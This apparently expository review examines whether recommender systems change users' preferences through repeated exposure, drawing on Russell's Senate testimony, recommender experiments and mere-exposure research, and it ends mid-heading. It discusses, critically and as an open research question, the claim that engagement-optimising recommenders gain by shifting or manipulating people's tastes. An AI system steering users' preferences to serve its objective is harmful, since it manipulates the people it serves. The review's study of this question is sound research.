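# How strongly repeated algorithmic exposure can reshape human preferences

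## What counts as a change in preference, and how its size is measured

A recommender predicts what a user will respond to and selects or ranks items accordingly. Recommenders pick the next song on a music service, the row of films on a television screen and the order of posts in a social media feed. They work largely from what a person has done before, so the same song, source or kind of content tends to recur, a pattern called curated repetition. Psychologists have long found that people often come to like a thing more after meeting it repeatedly, even without any reward, argument or new information. This is called the mere exposure effect. It raises the worry that recommenders might change what people want by choosing what they see repeatedly.

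The best-known version of this claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) argued that engineers train recommenders to maximise clicks or engagement, and that people whose choices are easy to predict yield more clicks. A system that makes people more predictable will therefore outscore one that only shows them what they already like. Russell thought that people with extreme views and tastes were probably more predictable, so he expected polarisation even from an algorithm with no political leaning. In December 2023, he wrote outright in a second submission, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that recommenders gradually modify people's preferences and personalities. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, claim that change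 can happen faster, writing that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend, but they cite no study for this.

Russell based the claim on theory and simulation, and told the senators that platform secrecy had ruled out large experiments. The simulations he cited are from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which he wrote with Carroll, Dragan and others. They wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

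A year earlier, zdgroff (2021), a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, had pointed out this gap in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did, arguing that any gain from making people more predictable would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they would click on anyway. A reader replying to the post suggested a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them.

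The dispute is partly about incentives. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems built to maximise long-run engagement have an incentive to shift preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. They also argue that systems that optimise only for the short term lack this incentive but can still push users in undesirable directions. Experiments can measure whether people's preferences move, and by how much, regardless of whether the shift serves the algorithm's objective.

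### Five explanations for one listening history

Suppose a music app starts playing techno to a listener who never asked for it, and three months later a third of what she hears is techno. The company's log of her plays is consistent with at least five explanations.

She may enjoy techno more than she used to, which is the case the claim is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing against another. Liking is how positively she rates techno when asked, and it can rise while she still ranks techno below jazz. For this claim, a preference is a lasting disposition to rank or choose one thing over another. A rise in liking counts as preference change once it outlasts the exposure and alters what she would pick, so one warm rating or one click is not enough.

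Or she may have learned what techno is like. Perhaps she expected it to be loud and monotonous and found that it wasn't. Her choices then change because her information changed, which does not count as a change in preference. Some economists would explain nearly all apparent changes in taste in this or a similar way. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker argued for treating tastes as constant. According to a critical summary in Mises Daily, they held that a person who comes to love a kind of music has built up "consumption capital", which makes each hour of listening yield more.

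Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a similar idea in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. A consumer gets utility *u* = α + **x**′β + ε from a bundle of goods **x**, where α is a known baseline, β is her true, fixed tastes and ε is noise. She does not know β and estimates it from her own history, in effect by running a regression, so her estimate can change even though β does not. What she learns depends on how the provider bundles her experiences. If the app plays techno mainly in her running playlist, she may attribute the pleasure of the run to the music. She would then appear to have developed a taste for techno, but the error would shrink once she heard it on its own. An experiment on preference therefore has to hold information fixed, for instance by using items that people can take in completely at first sight.

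Another possibility is that she has formed a habit of opening the app and pressing play, and techno comes on. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) would count this as a preference, because it defines preference to include automatic and unconscious processes as well as reflective ones. That definition seems too broad for testing the claim. A routine that stops when she changes apps depends on the app. But if she keeps choosing techno in a new setting, where jazz is just as easy to reach, the habit has become a disposition to choose it and counts as a preference.

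People choose from the options they are shown, so their choices can change when a platform changes those options, even if their preferences stay the same. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight arms of about a million users each. In each arm, the researchers swapped titles on the recommendation screens so that one category, such as unscripted shows, appeared more often and the rest less. Extra viewing of the promoted category would show that visibility affects choice, but not whether anyone's taste had changed, so an effect of the menu alone does not count as a change in preference.

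Last, the system may have found a taste the user already had, which does not count as a change in preference. Many recommenders suggest what similar users like, and sometimes this leads a user to music she has never tried but already has a taste for. She should then enjoy the first track about as much as the fiftieth, whereas a taste that repetition created should start weak and grow. Usage logs seldom contain the ratings needed to check this.

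Experiments can distinguish some of these. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran one on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly split the 750 films the system rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films in the second appeared only in surveys asking what the user expected of them, which brought the films to mind without endorsing them. The third group served as controls. Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Being brought to mind added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added 1.8. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predicted ratings, chiefly for films they had been unsure about. So a recommender can more than double the viewing of a film, but much of that increase may come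 from information, without any change in taste.

The closest real counterpart to the techno listener comes from Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not frequent listeners to electronic music and sent them a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants heard a different electronic genre each day and half heard only trance. Participants reported how often they would be open to an hour of electronic music. Between the start of the study and four weeks after the last mix, the share who would accept it at least weekly rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group.

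The change in participants' answers lasted, as a change in preference should. But every participant received mixes, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed without them. Participants also certainly learned something from sampling twenty unfamiliar genres, and their answers may reflect that learning rather than a change in preference. In a reaction-time test, their automatic associations with the music became more neutral, whereas a growing taste for it should have made them more positive.

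### What gets repeated

An app can play one track forty times, play forty different techno tracks, or serve forty songs, interviews and posts that all argue for the same thing. Evidence about one of these treatments does not automatically apply to the others.

Most laboratory work on mere exposure tests the effect of repeating an item. Feeds come closer to repeating a category, since they rarely show the same post forty times, though songs and advertisements are obvious exceptions. Repeating a category can change a preference only if liking spreads from the tracks a listener has heard to tracks she has not. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) assume this spread in their model of mere exposure in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They also caution that experiments with meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them, provide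 little direct evidence about recommenders. Their model does not distinguish seeing an item from consuming it, although scrolling past a title and listening to a whole track are clearly different amounts of exposure.

A repeated message that contains an argument is persuasion, and if attitudes shift, the argument may have caused the shift. Porcaro and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which songs with pro-integration lyrics reduced prejudice towards immigrants, whether or not listeners liked the music. The songs only conveyed the message, and the attitude that changed was about immigrants.

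The depth of the preference also matters. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. A taste for techno is fairly near the surface. Much of the public worry concerns political preferences, which are deeper, so a shift in musical taste is weak evidence about them.

### The feedback loop

A recommender, unlike a radio station with a short playlist, responds to what its users do. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a cycle in which a recommender trained on past engagement changes what people see next, the new exposure changes their behaviour, and the new behaviour becomes training data.

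A made-up example shows how the cycle can mislead an observer. Suppose our listener finishes half of the tracks she hears in every genre. In the first week, the app plays her 90 jazz tracks and 10 techno tracks, and by luck she finishes 7 of the 10. At the next retraining, the system estimates that she finishes 70% of techno and 50% of jazz, so it raises techno to 30 tracks in 100. In the second week she finishes 15 of those 30, her usual half. Her completed techno plays have more than doubled, although her taste has not changed. If each play also made her like techno slightly more, the system would detect the higher completion rate and play her still more of it. Researchers use formal models of this loop to study whether such small changes accumulate or fade.

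*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that once a recommender system retrains repeatedly, an observer cannot easily tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

Totals across a whole platform cannot show on their own whether each person's consumption has narrowed. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, applied a model of the feedback loop between users and recommendations to retail and music-streaming data. As simulated users followed more recommendations, individual consumption could become more varied even though collective demand often concentrated on popular items.

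Tastes also change without an algorithm. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing how a recommender's users change with how they would have changed under random recommendations. In an experiment, a control group provides the equivalent comparison, and the size of the effect is the difference between the groups.

### How large is large?

Studies measure liking on different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The standardised effect size, *d*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much individual scores vary. If exposed listeners rate techno 4.8 out of 7 on average, unexposed listeners rate it 4.0, and the SD is 1.5, then *d* is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53.

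Some reviews instead report a correlation, *r*, between exposure and liking. For two groups of equal size, *r* converts to *d* as *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). The pooled laboratory estimate for mere exposure, *r* = 0.26, is equivalent to about *d* = 0.54. The pooled estimate for the effect of choosing something on how much a person likes it is about *d* = 0.40.

A more intuitive measure than these numbers is the chance that a randomly chosen exposed person scores above a randomly chosen unexposed one, where 50% means no effect. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *z*. Another measure is how many people a shift moves past a threshold, such as the point at which they would choose techno over jazz. The table puts that threshold at the median, so 50 people in 100 start above it. The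 last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| *d* | Chance that an exposed person outscores an unexposed one | People in 100 who cross a line at the median | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 65% | 21 | about 55 |
| 0.40 | 61% | 16 | about 100 |
| 0.12 | 53% | 5 | about 1,100 |

A shift of 0.12 SD would be too small to notice in any one person, but it moves about 5 people in 100 across the median. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that is a lot of people, so small effects deserve attention. The number who cross depends on the threshold. If only 5 people in 100 were above it to begin with, the same shift raises that to a little over 6.

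Values of *d* from different designs are not directly comparable. In many exposure experiments, each participant rates both repeated and new items, and some researchers divide the average difference between the two ratings by the SD of those differences. That SD is often smaller than the SD between people, because a person's two ratings are usually similar, so *d* comes out larger. The same shift of 0.12 between-person SDs gives a within-person *d* of 0.19 if the two ratings correlate at 0.8, and 0.27 if they correlate at 0.9.

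Pooled estimates also suffer from publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not. Suppose the true effect is 0.12 and many teams test it with 50 people per group, as Porcaro and colleagues planned to. At that size, a result is significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.40 or more, and roughly 8 teams in 100 will get there in the expected direction by luck. If journals publish only those 8 results, the published average will be about 0.49, four times the true effect, and pooling them will put a narrow margin of error around that wrong estimate.

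Preregistration helps because researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, as Aridor and colleagues did for the MovieLens experiment. They then cannot quietly choose whichever outcome or subgroup came out significant. A registry entry cannot make a journal accept a null result, but it leaves a public record that the study was planned, so a reviewer can ask what happened to it.

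## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure: pooled size, shape and duration

Modern research on mere exposure began with *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), in which Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve people's attitude to it. Earlier studies, mostly of music, had suggested the same, but their methods were loose. Zajonc designed his experiments so that only the number of repetitions varied.

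He told 72 participants that the first experiment was about pronouncing foreign words. Each participant looked at cards printed with unfamiliar seven-letter words, for about two seconds a card, and repeated each word after the experimenter. The 86 cards were in random order and showed two words once each, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times. Two more words never appeared. The experimenter then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked participants to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each one meant something bad or something good.

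People guessed more positive meanings for words they had seen more often. Zajonc rotated the words between groups, so a word that one group saw 25 times was new to another. The result therefore could not be due to some words sounding more pleasant than others. People guessed more positive meanings for all twelve words at the higher frequencies, which would happen by chance in about one in 4,000 experiments.

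Saying a word repeatedly also makes it easier to say, so Zajonc ran the experiment again with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. Eleven of the twelve characters were rated more favorably when shown more often. He then used yearbook photographs of male students and, for the first time in these experiments, asked about liking directly: participants rated how much they thought they would like each man. Nine of the twelve faces got higher ratings when shown more often.

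Zajonc found a reliable effect but reported only significance tests, not effect sizes. His test results imply that the number of exposures explains about 7% of the variation within participants' ratings of the words and about 12% for the faces.

He also found that ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. He used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures raise the natural logarithm by about 0.01 for someone who has already met a word 1,000 times, but by 2.4 for someone who has met it once. On this account, an app that plays more jazz to a lifelong jazz listener should barely affect how much she likes jazz, but the same number of techno tracks could affect her liking for techno a good deal if it is new to her.

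### The pooled estimate

Two decades of similar experiments followed. In 1989, the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled the results of 208 of them in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between exposure and liking was *r* = 0.26, or about *d* = 0.54.

The experiments behind that average had very different results. Words, photographs and geometric shapes gave clear effects, while abstract paintings and drawings gave little or none. Brief exposures produced larger effects than long ones, and experiments with very many presentations tended to find smaller effects. The effect was larger when people gave their ratings after a delay rather than at once. *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc, 2000) notes that Bornstein also found a larger effect when people were worse at recognising what they had seen. According to *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020),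 Bornstein found a moderate effect when experimenters mixed several items in one presentation, but no significant effect when they repeated a single item on its own.

A feed mixes items, which favours an exposure effect. But a listener hears a song for three minutes at a time and soon recognises it, and both long exposure and recognition were associated with weaker effects in Bornstein's data. An effect of 0.54 is therefore probably too high for songs. It may be more accurate for a thumbnail or brand name seen for a second.

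This inference is shaky because Bornstein compared separate experiments, and those with brief exposures may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding about recognition is also disputed. Mrkva and Van Boven cite more recent studies in which the effect shrank or vanished when people were unaware of the exposures, and Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no effect for unrecognised items. The experiments Bornstein pooled also predate preregistration, so selective publication could have inflated the average effect.

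### A rise followed by a fall

Zajonc's logarithmic curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Matthew Montoya and colleagues tested whether liking eventually falls. They took 268 curves from 81 articles, each showing how people's ratings changed with the number of exposures, and estimated a slope and a quadratic term. If liking after *n* exposures is *a* + *bn* + *cn*², *b* was positive and *c* negative, so liking rises, peaks at *n* = −*b*/(2*c*), and then declines.

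This upside-down U appeared for images of every kind but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute, and when people rated the items only after seeing all of them. It also appeared for both single items and mixtures, which is hard to reconcile with Bornstein's finding of no significant effect for single items. Drawing on the same meta-analysis, Mrkva and Van Boven put the peak at roughly 60 exposures for experiments like theirs, but say it probably depends on the design and the items.

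An example shows how the shape of the curve affects the predicted gain. Suppose a quadratic curve starts at zero gain and peaks at 60 exposures. The gain after *n* exposures, as a share of the peak gain, is then 2(*n*/60) − (*n*/60)². The table compares this with a logarithmic curve, ln(1 + *n*)/ln(61), which has the same value at 60 exposures.

| Exposures | Quadratic curve, share of gain at 60 | Logarithmic curve, share of gain at 60 |
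|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 44% |
| 10 | 31% | 58% |
| 40 | 89% | 90% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | 0% | 117% |
| 300 | −1,500% | 139% |

If the gain at the peak were 0.54 SD, the quadratic curve would give gains of 0.09 SD after 5 exposures, 0.17 after 10 and 0.48 after 40. After 300 exposures, it would put liking about 8 SD below its starting point, which is absurd. A parabola has to fall as steeply as it rose and then keep falling, but liking doesn't. Few laboratory experiments go past a few dozen exposures, although Mrkva and Van Boven mention some in which Chinese characters appeared 81 or 243 times. The quadratic curve therefore describes the well-tested range reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much someone will like a song after hearing it several hundred times. The logarithmic curve has the opposite fault because it never falls, so it can't account for boredom.

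The number of exposures at which liking peaks is also uncertain. *Headlines win elections* (2023) reports that experiments reliably find an effect at about 10 presentations, but that it reverses at 30 or more for some kinds of item. It also cites meta-analytic evidence that effects are smallest at 40 presentations, whereas a curve peaking at 60 would still be close to its maximum there. Differences between items and designs could explain some of the conflict. For images, it seems safe to say that most of the gain comes within the first few dozen exposures, but the number at which liking starts to fall is unclear.

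It is unclear whether liking for music eventually falls with repeated hearings. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people rated melodies after hearing them 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. Liking was highest at 32 hearings, but only the difference between 32 hearings and none was clearly significant. This result fits Montoya and colleagues' exception for sounds but can't confirm it, because a peak at 60 hearings would be beyond the range tested.

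### Why repetition might raise liking

Zajonc thought that people are slightly wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. To test this, he recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while 14 people looked at the unfamiliar words from his first experiment. Their response to a word shrank as it was repeated and levelled off after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared late in the session still produced a strong response, so participants had not simply got used to the laboratory. In *Mere Exposure*, a later review, Zajonc described the process as a form of classical conditioning, in which the absence of anything unpleasant takes the place of the food given to Pavlov's dogs.

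If he was right, a feed could win people over to unfamiliar things within about ten exposures, after which further repetition would add little. Repetition would barely increase liking for genres a listener already knew. But reduced wariness does not explain why liking would later fall, and people may not be very wary to begin with. When Mrkva and Van Boven asked people how uneasy such items made them, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.00 for new items and 1.77 for items that had appeared nine times.

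Many psychologists prefer to explain the mere exposure effect by fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Pestonji (2022), in *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, compares two versions of this explanation. In the hedonic version, ease is pleasant in itself. In the attribution version, people sense that an item is easy to take in, don't realise that they have come across it before, and conclude that they must like it.

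The versions make different predictions about a listener who knows that an app has been pushing a song. If ease is pleasant in itself, her knowledge makes no difference. If she is mistaking familiarity for liking, as the attribution version holds, knowing the real cause should correct the mistake, and a visible label such as "recommended for you" might weaken the effect. The attribution version fits Bornstein's finding about recognition, but loses much of its support if that finding is wrong.

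Fluency is unlikely to be the only cause. In *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, Kirby (2014) ran six experiments with letters, made-up words and abstract images. In all six, liking for repeated items rose more when participants mentally rehearsed them. Kirby argued that the attribution version of the fluency account cannot explain this. If the result carries over to feeds, people's liking should grow more for a song they hum later than for a post they scroll past, even if the platform logs one exposure for each.

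None of this accounts for a fall in liking. The usual explanation is psychologists' two-factor model. Repetition gets people used to an item, which makes them like it more, but it also bores them, which makes them like it less. Habituation has the larger effect at first, and boredom does later. The model predicts that a recommender can repeat an item too often, and that the same number of plays should raise liking more when spread out than when packed together.

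In *When twice is better than once*, Palumbo, Di Domenico and colleagues (2021) tested spacing by asking just 27 younger and 27 older adults to rate made-up words on a 9-point scale. Some words were repeated immediately and others after six other words. The second rating was higher than the first for 50% of the spaced words and only 4% of the back-to-back words. A second experiment, with faces, also favoured spacing. But when a word is repeated immediately, people can give the same rating they gave a few seconds earlier, and after six other words they may have forgotten it. Some of the rises among spaced words could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, so the gap between 50% and 4% overstates the benefit of spacing.

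A feed that responds to skips might unintentionally limit boredom. If a listener skips a track she has tired of, the system will play it less, and her liking may recover. Participants in an experiment with a fixed number of exposures cannot skip, so laboratory results may overstate how often people reach the point where further exposure reduces liking.

### Experiments on standing out

Mrkva and Van Boven propose instead that people come to like repeated items more because those items are salient, meaning they stand out from what surrounds them. Salience depends on relative frequency, so an item that appears nine times stands out among items that appear once, but not among items that appear 27 times.

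They saw a hint of this in older experiments with Chinese characters. On a scale from −3 to 3, characters that participants had seen nine times scored an average of 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. These figures come from separate experiments, so something else could explain the differences.

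Mrkva and Van Boven then ran five online experiments of their own, with between 100 and 400 participants each. Most of the items were Chinese characters, Turkish words or pieces of an abstract painting. The table gives the gains in liking on the same −3 to 3 scale. The last column divides each gain by the SD of individual ratings. Bornstein's pooled figure was standardized differently.

| Experiment | Comparison | Gain in liking | Gain in SDs |
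|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine showings against none, in one slideshow | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Nine showings against none, with a search task added | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Item that participants searched for against the others | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Nine showings against one, in one slideshow | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Nine showings against one, in separate groups | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Most frequent items in a slideshow against least frequent | 0.17 | 0.10 |
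| 5 | Item in an odd shade of grey against the others | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The third experiment separated the effects of relative and absolute frequency. Some participants watched slideshows that mixed items appearing one, three and nine times. Others watched slideshows of only two items, which appeared equally often. In the second group, the benefit of nine showings over one was less than half as large but did not disappear, so absolute repetition seems to have some effect of its own.

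In the fourth experiment, an item that appeared nine times was the most frequent in the slideshow for half the participants and the least frequent for the other half. Higher relative frequency raised liking, but absolute frequency made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for relative frequency. Liking rose only for items with positive meanings. It did not change for words such as "pain" and "bankrupt", or for characters that participants believed meant something bad. On this evidence, repetition alone in a feed is unlikely to make people like something they already dislike.

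The other results in the table come from experiments that changed salience but not frequency. In the second experiment, participants pressed a key whenever one randomly chosen item appeared. This raised liking for that item far more than repetition did, though finding a target may be rewarding in itself. In the fifth, nine items shared the screen for equal lengths of time and one was a different shade of grey. Mrkva and Van Boven also varied how well items contrasted with the background, to make some easier to read. Standing out and being easy to read raised liking by similar amounts, and neither effect depended on the other.

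The experiments show that salience can raise liking and that relative frequency matters more than raw counts. They are weaker evidence that salience is the main cause of the ordinary exposure effect. In the first experiment's statistical analysis, salience accounted for about three times as much of the gain as either fluency or reduced unease. But participants rated how much an item had stood out and how much they liked it in the same questionnaire, and people may remember the items they like as the ones that stood out. Mrkva and Van Boven also accept that people judge fluency partly by comparison, so an effect of relative frequency does not rule out fluency as a cause.

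The difference between absolute and relative frequency matters for recommenders because a platform controls both how often a user sees something and its share of the feed. If liking depends on absolute frequency, a heavy user should change more than a light user whose feed has the same proportions. If it depends on relative frequency, the two should change about equally. An app that raised techno from 10 tracks in 100 to 30 would make it more prominent, but if the app played almost nothing else, techno would no longer stand out and the user would notice the occasional jazz track instead.

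### How long the gain lasts

In most laboratory experiments, people rate the items within minutes of the last exposure, too soon to tell a lasting change from a passing reaction. All five of Mrkva and Van Boven's experiments did this, and the lack of later ratings matters especially for their theory. If an item is rated higher because it stands out in a particular slideshow, the gain might well fade once the slideshow ends and other things compete for attention.

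Evidence from experiments lasting several days is older and weaker. Zajonc described a 1937 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Maslow projected 15 paintings on four successive days. Six days after the last session, Maslow showed them again among 15 unseen paintings by the same artists, and participants preferred the familiar ones, so the effect was more than a momentary reaction. But Zajonc warned that participants in studies of this period often answered aloud in front of one another, and that experimenters often revealed their own tastes beforehand.

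Bornstein's finding that effects were larger with a delay between exposure and rating gives more support to the idea that the gain lasts. One possible explanation, from the two-factor model, is that boredom wears off faster than familiarity. Another, from the attribution version of fluency, is that people forget where they met an item and so become more likely to mistake familiarity for liking. But the comparison is again between experiments, and those with a delay may also have used different items and methods.

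There is little laboratory evidence on how much of the effect remains after several weeks, and Porcaro and colleagues' four-week follow-up had no control group. Showing that mere exposure creates lasting preferences would require randomly assigning people to repetition or none and testing their choices a month later.

### Spread to things never shown

In an experiment with 205 students, Monahan and colleagues tested whether liking spreads from repeated items to similar ones. They flashed Chinese characters or random polygons on a screen for 5 milliseconds each, too briefly for anyone to make them out. One group saw 5 items five times each, another saw 25 items once each, and a control group saw nothing beforehand. Students in the first two groups then rated, from 1 to 5, the items they had seen, new items of the same kind, and items of the other kind.

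Across those two groups, average liking was 3.03 for items that had been flashed, 2.94 for new items of the same kind and 2.56 for items of the other kind. The difference between the first two averages was not significant, so liking seems to have spread almost completely to new items of the same kind.

Both exposure groups saw 25 flashes from a single category, but those who saw 5 items repeatedly rated everything higher, including new items, than those who saw 25 different ones. An app that plays forty different techno tracks is more like the group that saw different items, so it may produce a smaller mere-exposure effect than forty plays spread over a few tracks would.

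The repeated-exposure group also rated items of the other kind higher. Fluency cannot easily explain this, since seeing polygons does not make Chinese characters easier to read. Monahan and colleagues suggest that repetition improves people's mood. In a separate experiment with 74 students, those who had seen repeated flashes reported being happier than those who had seen only new ones (3.67 versus 3.21 on a 5-point scale, a difference of about 0.56 SD).

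If mood is the cause, some of the spread of liking has little to do with preference. A good mood that raises ratings of characters and polygons alike leaves their order unchanged, so only the extra liking for the repeated kind could alter what someone would choose. The spread itself also needs firmer evidence. Pestonji tested exposure to a category as well as to particular items and found no exposure effect in those experiments, though later experiments in the same thesis did find one.

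People can also tire of a whole category. In *Changing the Tune*, researchers played people a series of musical pieces that all expressed the same emotion. As the number of pieces rose from one to eight, people's liking for music with that emotion fell. By the eighth, they liked a piece with a contrasting emotion significantly better. A listener might therefore tire of similar techno tracks long before hearing any one of them often enough to be bored with it.

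## Failed replications of the exposure effect and the conditions it needs

*Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports that Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University found no mere exposure effect for faces in either older or younger people. Earlier research had suggested that the effect would be stronger in older people. The team tested this first because they hoped to help new care home residents warm to staff and neighbours sooner by repeatedly showing them photographs.

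Chow and colleagues ran four similar experiments, each with 50 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. Participants saw 24 neutral faces, some more often than others, and said whether each was a man or a woman, a task that made them look at the faces. Five to ten minutes later they saw those faces mixed with 24 new ones and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they thought they would like each person. Zajonc had asked almost the same question about his yearbook photographs. Chow and colleagues found "substantial evidence against a main effect of repetition on liking ratings" in every experiment.

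The result held when the researchers excluded people who had done badly at identifying men and women, so inattention doesn't explain it. They also argued that their method could detect differences, because both age groups preferred the younger faces. But that preference may be strong, so detecting it does not prove that the ratings could detect a subtle effect.

Chow and colleagues suggested two explanations. One is the "decline effect", in which a finding shrinks as researchers test it on broader populations. Selective publication would produce the same pattern. The other is that faces are a special case, since people may be reluctant to say that they like or dislike a stranger on sight, so the ratings could hide a real change. But other researchers have found exposure effects with faces, including Palumbo and colleagues, who also tested older adults. In *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013),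 de Zilva, Vu and colleagues found that clearly visible faces seemed more pleasant the more often people had seen them (*d* = 0.86). So exposure can affect ratings of faces, although Palumbo's team had only 54 participants in their experiment with faces and Chow's team had about 400 in all.

*Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* lists five earlier failures, from 1985 to 2009, and notes that others may have gone unpublished. By contrast, *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* reports four experiments in which the effect appeared consistently, whether the researchers had put people in a good or bad mood.

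### A small effect in a large sample

Large samples help to establish how big the effect is when it appears. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for the three experiments in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, and analysed data from 2,896 of them. In the first two experiments, people watched the made-up words FEVKANI and LOKANTA appear for a second at a time. One word appeared between 2 and 12 times and the other once or never. In the third, which the researchers preregistered, one invented food brand appeared 12 times, another appeared twice and a third never appeared.

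People liked the more frequent item slightly better, by an average of 0.13 points for words and 0.09 for brands on a 9-point scale. The within-person *d* was 0.07 for words and 0.05 for brands. These *d* values look especially small because each person rated only one word or brand of each kind, so individual tastes added a lot of noise. But the raw gains are small too. Among people who remembered correctly which brand had appeared more, brands shown 12 times were rated 0.15 points higher than brands not shown, or about 2% of the scale. In the first experiment by Mrkva and Van Boven, the gain from nine showings was about 10% of the scale.

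Van Dessel and colleagues also used three indirect tests of liking. In one, people sorted words with two keys, and they were slightly faster when the word they had seen more often shared a key with pleasant words (*d* = 0.15 and 0.18 in the two experiments). In another, a brand flashed up just before a Chinese character, and people called the character pleasant about 1 percentage point more often when they had seen the brand more. The third measured whether seeing a made-up word helped people recognise pleasant words faster, and it showed no effect. But its two halves correlated at only 0.43, compared with about 0.86 for the sorting task, so it may have been too noisy to detect one.

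Liking did not rise steadily with the number of showings. Participants with accurate memories liked words shown twice 0.38 points more than words never shown, but no other comparison between words showed a significant gain, including 12 showings against one. Results for brands were similar, with two showings raising liking about as much as 12. The gains did not differ significantly from pair to pair, so Van Dessel and colleagues could not rule out chance.

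Memory also seemed to matter. Only 56% of participants in the first two experiments correctly remembered which word had appeared more often, and the gain in liking was significant only among them. Bornstein's meta-analysis suggested the opposite, that recognition weakens the effect. But the difference between people with accurate and inaccurate memories was significant only when the researchers pooled the ratings with the indirect tests, not for the ratings alone. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to remember, so those who did may have paid more attention, although in the third experiment the pattern on the indirect test held among people who said they were engaged.

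### How much of the effect is "mere"

Zajonc defined mere exposure as only making a thing accessible to perception. Kirby's rehearsal experiments, supervised by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, suggest that what people do with the thing while perceiving it also matters. In one experiment, students had to keep four letters in mind and press the space bar whenever one of them appeared. Four other letters appeared as often but required no response. Students later preferred the letters they had rehearsed. This preference was just as strong when other students pressed the space bar for the unrehearsed letters instead, so pressing it was not the cause.

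Across the experiments, Kirby estimated that rehearsed items beat equally frequent unrehearsed ones by *d* = 0.44. Unrehearsed items beat completely new ones by 0.25, and rehearsed items beat new ones by 0.54, which happens to match Bornstein's pooled estimate. (The figures do not add up because they come from different sets of experiments.)

Exposure without rehearsal raised liking, but by less than half as much as exposure with it. Kirby also pointed out that Zajonc's own participants had probably been rehearsing, since they said the "Turkish" words aloud or believed they were in a study of language learning or visual memory. If many later experiments also encouraged rehearsal, the pooled estimate reflects a good deal of mental work that someone scrolling through a feed doesn't do, and 0.25 may be a better guide to a feed's effect.

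The letters that Kirby's students rehearsed were also the ones they were looking for. Part of the result may therefore come from the reward of finding a target, as in Mrkva and Van Boven's search task. Swapping the key press doesn't rule this out, because students still had to confirm each target silently. Either way, people's liking depended on what they did with the items as well as on how often they saw them.

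Beliefs about frequency can affect preferences even without exposure. Van Dessel and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers told people that one word would appear often and another rarely. Before either had appeared, people favoured the supposedly frequent word on some indirect tests, provided they could recall which was which. This suggests that people sometimes infer value from frequency, perhaps because they assume that common things are safe.

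### Forty front pages and an election

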